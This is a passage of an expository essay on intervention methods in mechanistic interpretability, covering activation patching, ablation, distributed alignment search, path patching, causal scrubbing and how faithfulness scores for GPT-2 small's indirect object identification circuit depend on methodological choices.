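# Methodological assumptions in mechanistic interpretability: the choice of component, perturbation and response

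## How an intervention experiment on a language model works

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by finding the internal parts that cause it. Most of its evidence comes from intervention experiments. A researcher picks a part of a network to study (the *component*), changes something while the network is running (the *perturbation*), and measures the shift in output that the experiment counts as the effect (the *response*). The number that measures the response, such as a probability, is the *metric*.

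Researchers usually run these experiments on language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text. Many of the best-known results concern GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers use it largely because it is much smaller than current models, so they can test its internal parts one at a time.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a *transformer*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this basic design as standard across GPT, Gemini and Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its newer models.

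A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds its output to.

Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP. An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the current token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. Researchers say that the head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. The head then adds a transformed mixture of the vectors at those tokens to the residual stream at the current position. It computes three sets of vectors from the residual stream, called queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head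 attends, and the values determine what it adds. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position on its own. In GPT-2 small it expands the vector to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. A *neuron* is one of those hidden units, and its output is a single number. Usage varies on this, and as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out, the word can also refer to one dimension of any activation, an *activation* being the value that some part of the network takes in a particular run. The same paper gives the update that one layer makes, leaving out a rescaling step that transformers also apply:

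$$h^{l+1} = h^l + \text{MHA}^l(h^l) + \text{MLP}^l\big(h^l + \text{MHA}^l(h^l)\big)$$

Here $h^l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ and MHA is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. Each component adds its output to this stream, so a researcher can remove or replace one term and run the rest of the network on the altered sum.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, and it equals the logarithm of the odds between the two. A logit difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

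A component can be a part of the architecture, such as a head or neuron, or something a researcher has to find, such as a direction or subspace. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a *direction* as a weighted combination of the numbers in an activation vector, with the same weights for every input. A *subspace* is the space that one or more directions span. Researchers use directions and subspaces because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A concept may instead lie along a direction that combines many neurons, though researchers disagree about how far to prefer such directions to neurons.

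There are infinitely many directions, so nobody can test them all. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) narrows the choice. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few learned features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training favours solutions in which only a few entries are active on any given input. The rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ only approximates the original. Training does not specify what the features mean, so a person or another language model has to label them afterwards.

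### Activation patching

The workhorse among intervention methods is *activation patching*, which replaces an internal state in one run of the model with its value from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs on a pair of prompts:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
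2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.

If the patched model moves towards "Paris", the component carried something that matters for the answer. To say how far it moved, Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

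$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose that the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patch has raised the score by 6 of the 8 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so recovery is 6/8, or 75%. A patch that raised the score only to −1 would recover 3/8, or 37.5%, and "Rome" would still have the higher logit. Recovery can also be negative, if a patch lowers the score below −4, or exceed 100%, if it raises the score above 4. A component's recovery is not its share of the total effect, because if one component only passes on what an earlier one supplies, patching either of them can recover the same 75%.

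A researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest, such as all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and plots the scores. A component can be as large as the entire residual stream at one layer and position. *Whole-state patching* means copying the whole state at a location, without any learned parameters.

Researchers can also run the procedure in the other direction, patching corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas the reverse tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and a component can pass one test but fail the other.

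Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" traces the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version of the same sentence traces the parts that represent the language. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts are both English sentences about where a landmark stands. A component that represents only those shared facts takes much the same value in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing, however much the model depends on it.

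### Ablation, single directions and distributed alignment search

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's behavior changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero may be far from the values the component normally takes. If a neuron sits near 5 on every ordinary input, later layers may rely on that 5 as a constant, and setting it to zero disrupts them even though the neuron carried no information about the particular input. Mean ablation avoids this by substituting the component's average over some set of texts, and resampling ablation by substituting its value on another, randomly chosen input. A researcher can also add random noise. Mueller and colleagues say zero and mean ablation have high recall and low precision, meaning that they reveal when a component matters to the model, even if it matters for reasons unrelated to the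 task.

Patching does not have to replace a whole activation. Makelov and colleagues give the formula for patching along a single direction $v$, a vector of length 1. If $a$ is the activation in the run that supplies the value and $b$ is the activation in the run that receives it, then

$$b_{\text{patched}} = b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v$$

In a two-dimensional example with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a = (5, 2)$ and $b = (1, 3)$, the dot product with $v$ is 4.6 for $a$ and 3.0 for $b$. The patch therefore adds $1.6v$ to $b$, producing $(1.96, 4.28)$. This vector matches $a$ along $v$ and $b$ at right angles to $v$, but neither run produced it.

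The formula requires a choice of $v$. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a way of learning $v$. A toy example in the paper shows why this might be needed. A network with two inputs and two hidden units computes AND, so its output is positive only if both inputs are 1. The hypothesis is that the network represents each input separately and then combines them. However, its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of the two.

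Suppose a researcher runs this network on (0, 1) and patches in the first hidden unit from a run on (1, 1). If that unit held the first input, the output should be positive, as it is for (1, 1). It is about −0.26, and a researcher who stopped there would reject the hypothesis. But if the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and then rotates back, the output is about 0.08, as predicted, so the hypothesis was right and the first test failed because it patched the wrong component.

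In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. DAS starts from a hypothesis about which variable the network computes, and from pairs of inputs for which that hypothesis predicts the output after a swap. It then keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, so that swapping the chosen coordinates produces the predicted output as often as possible. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accurately describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, but DAS differs greatly from whole-state patching in that it uses the predicted response to help select the component.

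### The indirect object identification circuit

The most common example in this literature is *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and tried to explain how GPT-2 small performs it. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects, and varied which of the two names came first. Across 100,000 such prompts, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because the right answer is a single token and so is easy to score.

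A simple procedure solves the task by finding all the names so far (John, Mary, John), discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does this with a *circuit*, a subgraph of the network that carries out a specific task. The circuit they describe has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
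|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the output of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the final "to", where it reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
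| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do much of the Name Movers' work when a researcher ablates those heads |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits with *path patching*. This variant changes what one head sends directly to a chosen destination while holding all other heads at their original values, so it separates the head's direct effect from its effects through later heads. The replacement activations came from prompts with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and no single answer is right. Patching the three Name Movers one at a time caused large drops in the logit difference.

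Wang and colleagues then found that the Name Movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, they computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The experiments on the S-Inhibition heads are more elaborate, and to my mind more telling about mechanism—

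they separate two signals that those heads might carry. One is the identity of the repeated name, and the other is its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues built sets of prompts that reversed one signal or both, and patched the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts into ordinary runs. Reversing the identity signal alone cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal alone took it to −0.99, and reversing both took it to −3.16, at which point the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Position therefore counts for more than identity.

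Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating every head outside it. They computed the averages over the three-name prompts, separately for each template to preserve the grammar. With only the circuit's heads intact, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. This is the source of the often-quoted figure of 87% of the model's performance. The figure measures *faithfulness*, which is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. Unlike the recovery score above, it is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with no corrupted baseline subtracted.

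### Three choices behind one result

The component in this experiment was the attention head. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact, so the 26 heads operate alongside every MLP in the network. The model still performed well when they ablated any single MLP after the first layer, but it could not do the task when they ablated all of those later MLPs together. Choosing a different component would have given a different kind of description. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the same task to look for a single direction that encodes the order of the two names. They patched between prompts beginning "Mary and John" and prompts beginning "John and Mary", and trained the direction so that the patch would reverse the model's preference.

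The perturbation was mean ablation, with averages taken over prompts containing three different names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averages over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that some name is repeated, and heads that detect repetition could have looked dispensable. Wang and colleagues chose the three-name prompts to avoid this. However, the averages still preserve whatever the three-name prompts share with the IOI prompts. A head that helps establish that a person's name should come next can be left out of the circuit and still contribute through its average value. The circuit therefore explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" much more than it explains why the model predicts a name at all.

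The response was the change in logit difference between the two names. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability it gives to the right name is only 49%, because other words take up much of the rest. A perturbation could therefore make "the" the most likely next word without changing the logit difference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own IOI prompts, though that figure may be based on a different definition of success.

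Some of the findings seem to describe the network rather than the experiment. For example, heads 5.5 and 6.9 also show the induction pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no names or indirect objects. The count of 26 heads depends partly on the researchers' choices, because eight of them are Backup Name Movers, which Wang and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily by keeping heads whose effect exceeded a 2% threshold. The 87% figure is harder to classify, since later work found that it changes with the details of the ablation. The claim that most readers take from the paper, that GPT-2 small finds "Mary" by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it, is the hardest to classify.

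## The view that careful experiments locate real mechanisms

Many researchers hold that intervention experiments find real parts of a network's mechanism, provided that the inputs and tests suit the question. They argue that a patched run differs from an unpatched one only in the state the researcher replaced, so the patch must have caused any change in the output. On this view, if two experiments seem to locate a behaviour in different places, they most likely tested different things, and a careful reader can usually tell what each one tested from the prompts and the direction of the patch.

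The argument establishes only what the patch did. Supporters differ in how readily they go further and conclude that the component does the same job when nobody intervenes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes furthest, describing patching as a way to "make definitive causal claims". Heimersheim and Nanda give the fullest statement of the view and are much more cautious. They recommend patching over ablation in most situations, but much of their advice is about how to avoid misreading the results.

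### Noising and denoising

The Eiffel Tower experiment tested sufficiency, a procedure researchers call *denoising*. The reverse procedure, *noising*, tests necessity by patching corrupted activations into a clean run. Noising need not involve random noise, since the corrupted activations usually come from another ordinary prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why the two tests can give different results. Components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1, whereas an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is 1.

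| Circuit | Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | Finding about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 | Necessary, but not sufficient |
| C = A OR B | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Sufficient, but not necessary |

B gives the same results as A, and C passes both tests in both circuits. Denoising alone would miss A and B in the AND circuit, and noising alone would miss them in the OR circuit. Patching components in pairs would reveal A and B in either circuit, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, so patching single heads in both directions takes much less compute.

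In real networks, a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate. Wang and colleagues found redundant heads in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the Backup Name Movers took over. Anyone who relied on that test alone would conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter.

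Heimersheim and Nanda also imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring only the head fails because the neuron then receives "Nobel" with a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring only the neuron brings back the whole behaviour, since its clean value already includes what the head contributed. So a component that passes a denoising test may be only the last step in a longer circuit.

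The terms are used well beyond this guide, though not uniformly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default to test necessity and offers denoising to test sufficiency. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests sufficiency by setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero. This test is harder than denoising in one respect, because the circuit must work without the rest of the network. It is also less natural, because a network does not normally run with most of its parts at zero.

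### Choosing the corrupted prompt

The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much as the direction. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the IOI task, where the clean prompt names John, Mary and John in that order.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
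| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All of the names, and whether any repeats |

They advise starting with narrow contrasts, such as the one in the second row, when exploring a model, because these help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. The researcher then applies noising to every component outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives.

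*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the narrow approach to counting letters. The clean prompt asks for the number of a's in "apple". One corrupted prompt changes the word to "ada", and another changes the letter to "p". Both change the right answer from one to two, but the first traces how the model handles the word and the second traces how it handles the letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) does something similar for multiple-choice questions by changing either the symbol or the content of the right option. It notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

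Zhang and Nanda show that this choice can have a large effect. In their main IOI experiments, they corrupted only the second "John", and patching missed at least two of the three Name Movers. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and measured the logit difference, they detected all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, but none of the S-Inhibition heads. Either experiment alone gives a misleading picture of the circuit. The careful view can explain this disagreement, because together the results fit the account that Wang and colleagues had already given, in which the S-Inhibition heads carry information about the repeated name and the Name Movers copy the other name.

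### Gaussian noise and token replacement

A researcher can also corrupt a prompt without writing a second one, by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words (the vectors that enter the first layer). Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to argue that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested how much that finding depends on the noise. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length and compared two corruptions. The first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The second, *symmetric token replacement*, swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower.

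They then restored the clean MLP activations at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but that peak largely disappeared with token replacement, whichever metric they used. Across different window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with token replacement.

On IOI, token replacement and noise detected different heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads. Noise detected no Name Movers, two S-Inhibition heads, and a Duplicate Token head that token replacement missed. All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, so neither method was finding heads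 at random.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal processing by giving it inputs unlike anything in training. Part of their evidence comes from head 0.10, a Duplicate Token head that should help the model but appeared to hurt it under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

The other evidence concerns the Name Movers, which put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name on clean prompts. After token replacement, they behave the same way with the two names reversed, because the corrupted prompt is itself an ordinary IOI sentence. After noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference under token replacement but only 49% under noise, so the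 noise had evidently damaged something else that the Name Movers rely on.

Patching several layers at once also makes results harder to interpret. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a whole window of MLP layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Using noise and probability, as Meng and colleagues had, they found that joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers in a window might jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone, as in the AND circuit. Alternatively, restoring all of them might keep corrupted information from passing through the window. In either case, a peak from joint patching describes the window as a whole and does not show that a fact is stored at layer 16.

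These results count against noise, but Zhang and Nanda say they do not claim that findings obtained with it are illusory or overly inflated. Noise does not always give sharper peaks than token replacement. In their tests on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave peaks up to 4 times sharper on addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication.

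A more charitable explanation for some of the differences is that noise removes more information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes which landmark the prompt is about, whereas noise can also hide the fact that it is about a landmark. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested such a case in GPT-2 small in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Their prompts read "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number, and the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Sending a noisy version of the number through head 5.6 reduced that to 82.5%, and sending it through head 6.1 reduced it to 83.9%. Sending a different number through either head left it at about 88%.

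Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these two heads help the model recognise that the token is a number, whatever its value. Zhang and Nanda's results fit that idea. They studied another numerical task, greater-than, in which the model has to finish "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Head 6.1 appeared important on every metric they tried when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but on none when they changed the last two digits of the year to "01". If head 6.1 does recognise numbers, the noise experiments correctly identified it as important, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it helps the model compare them.

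Even so, token replacement is the better default, because the researcher knows exactly what changed. Adding noise removes an unknown amount of information, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the success of this method is highly sensitive to the noise level. At a slightly lower level than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still answer correctly, which leaves nothing to restore.

### Path patching

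Wang and colleagues used path patching to separate a head's direct effect from its effects through later heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned the method into a general test of claims about which routes through a network matter.

Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times in this formula, once for each route to the output. Path patching gives each occurrence its own copy of the input:

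$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Suppose that $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ squares its input. For an input of 1, the output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$. If a researcher replaces the output of $f_0$ with its value for an input of 0, as in ordinary patching, the output becomes $1^2 + 0 + 1 = 2$, a drop of 10. To find out how much of that drop comes through $f_1$, the researcher changes only $x_3$ to 0. The output is then $1^2 + 2 + 1 = 4$, so 8 of the 10 come through $f_1$ and the other 2 come through the direct route.

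*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used the method to check whether MLP 10 contributes directly to the answer. It sent the altered date (with "01" as its last two digits) only along the direct path from MLP 10 to the logits, so any change in the logits has to be due to MLP 10 itself, not later components. Wang and colleagues could find the Name Movers for the same reason. All other heads were held at their original values, so the Backup Name Movers could not compensate.

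To test a whole hypothesis, a researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and gives all the others a different input. If the list is right, the output should barely change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score the result as

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unlisted paths get the new input}}{\text{average change when all the paths get it}}$$

They applied this to induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. According to the standard account, an induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "A" again, the head attends to the token that followed the first "A" and predicts "B". It can locate that token because a head in the previous layer marks each token with the one before it.

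The paths this account describes explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads did on ordinary web text, even though the account is plausible and easy to illustrate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at where the prediction failed and added paths in stages, including paths that let the heads match several tokens at once. They also found that one head tends to copy words from earlier in the text even when no pattern repeats. The final version explained 73.5%. I think this supports careful experiments more strongly than a high score at the first attempt would have, because it shows that the test can reject an explanation that many researchers found convincing.

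The score measures whether the listed paths are sufficient to explain the output, so even a high score does not establish that the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a model whose answer is decided by a majority vote of several identical components. Any set that includes a majority of them explains the output perfectly, even if it leaves out the rest, which do the same work.

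### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information flows, but not what the information is. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test of both. The researcher specifies which variable each component is thought to compute. If that is right, replacing a component's activation with its activation on any other input that gives the variable the same value should preserve the model's performance.

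Suppose the inputs are lists of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3. This is true of both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing A's activation on one list with its activation on the other should not hurt performance. If the hypothesis gives a component no role, its activation can be replaced with one from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all of these replacements at once, working back from the output to the inputs, and then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

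A vague explanation is unlikely to pass a causal scrubbing test. Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that decides whether a string of brackets balances. Their hypothesis was that some heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets and check that the string starts with an opening one, while another head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The scrubbed model kept 88% of its performance when the hypothesis specified the details of only the first part, 84% when it specified only those of the second, and 72% when it specified both. The full test combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so there were many places where a small error in the hypothesis could lower performance.

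In Redwood Research's tests on induction heads, the standard account preserved 35% of performance and a refined version preserved 86%. These figures can't be compared with the lower ones from path patching, because Redwood used text on which induction was likely to help, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used general web text and a different score.

Causal scrubbing can still pass a false hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the test data, no replacement can separate them, so a component that detects one will pass as a detector of the other. The scores are also hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, admitted a few months later to being unsure whether an explanation that scored 50% was mostly right or basically wrong. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, and that few researchers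 had built on the method, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

### Current practice

Much of the careful view's advice is now routine. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), activation patching is the causal tool behind most methods for finding circuits, and the choice of corruption matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, enforces part of this advice. It finds circuits using corrupted prompts that change the answer, and tests whether a circuit is robust using prompts that don't change it, such as ones with an added distraction. If a user tries to find a circuit with the second kind, the software logs a warning or stops with an error.

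Practical limits still lead researchers to use weaker tests. Patching usually requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged text, excludes all corruptions that add or remove tokens from its patching experiments. Noise avoids this problem and remains in use. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses noise to replace the embeddings of a trigger phrase that makes a model switch from English to French.

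The compute required also limits path patching. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) checks its findings with path patching on Gemma-2-2B because the procedure takes too much compute on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The term "path patching" has also become less precise. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), it measures one head's total effect on another, including any effect through the heads between them that Wang and colleagues designed their version to exclude.

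Few supporters would now rest a claim on a single experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends combined evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports growing calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

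The IOI circuit meets much of this standard. Wang and colleagues used it to predict a failure of the model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should cause errors. They added a middle sentence about Mary having a good day, so that both names occurred twice, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model did so only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the experiment could still have proved the prediction wrong.

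The same circuit did badly on their hardest test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

This result is compatible with the careful view, because that view does not require experiments to give a complete account. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching supports no conclusions about prompts unlike those tested, and that they typically do not claim to have found the smallest possible circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that path patching could prove a hypothesis only if someone tested every possible input, which rules out the textbook's "definitive" claims. A good design provides a narrower claim with better support.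 For IOI, the claim would be that on sentences built from 15 templates, and compared with sentences that name three different people, these heads carry much of the information that leads GPT-2 small to prefer "Mary" to "John".

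## The view that a finding holds only relative to its method

Supporters of careful experiments already treat the prompts and the direction of a patch as part of what an experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, go further. They argue that to define a circuit, a researcher must specify not only the task and prompts but also how to remove the rest of the network and how to score what remains. Changing either of these last two can change which circuit is best. On this view, "the IOI circuit" means the IOI circuit under a particular ablation and metric.

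### Six choices in a faithfulness test

Miller and colleagues identify six choices researchers make when testing a circuit by ablation. The table lists the main options alongside those used to obtain the 87% score for the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Main options | Choice behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Attention heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
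| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt | Average over three-name prompts |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Remove clean values from a clean run (noising), or restore them in a corrupted run (denoising) | Remove |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement (everything outside it) | Complement |

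A *node* is a whole part of the network, such as a head. Ablating it changes what every later part receives from it. An *edge* connects one node to another, so ablating it changes only what the second node receives from the first. A *branch* is a complete path from the input to the output, as in path patching. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

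What counts as a good score depends on whether the experiment noises or denoises components, and on whether those components are the circuit or its complement. If a circuit does the whole task, noising it should destroy the behaviour and denoising it should restore the behaviour. Doing either to the complement should make little difference.

Noising the complement and denoising the circuit can both show that a circuit is sufficient. Denoising is the more lenient test because the restored heads send clean information to every later part of the network, including along edges outside the circuit.

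Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of methodological choices. Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit differs from Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall in four of the six choices. Two published faithfulness scores therefore usually come from different tests as well as different circuits.

### Retesting the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves some edges outside the circuit in place, such as those directly from the Previous Token heads to the Name Movers. Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, still using average values and the specified token positions. The isolated circuit then recovered close to 150% of the full model's logit difference, according to their LessWrong post, *Transformer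 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

A score of 150% is not better than 100%, because it means the circuit leaves out edges that help determine GPT-2 small's output. The full model's average logit difference is 3.56, so 150% corresponds to about 5.3, which the omitted edges must normally reduce. A score below 0% is worse still, because the isolated circuit then gives the repeated name the higher logit.

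Miller and colleagues think scores outside 0% to 100% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident and might have led them to choose different edges. The edge test also matches the published hypothesis best. The 87% is for a larger set of edges than the one in the circuit diagram.

Ablating nodes sometimes gives a higher score than ablating edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on repeating a token from earlier in a sequence. The search selected a core set of edges under every condition. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept all the outgoing edges of the core's nodes than when it kept only the core edges. No fixed correction could therefore convert a node score into an edge score.

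The other changes that Miller and colleagues made to the IOI test also mattered:

- Replacing averages with values from individual three-name prompts lowered the scores. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes but not when they ablated edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the relevant ones, consistently lowered the scores.
- Prompts in which the repeated name comes first, such as the standard one about John and Mary, scored higher than prompts in which it comes second.
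- Computing the average over more three-name prompts raised the score, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%.

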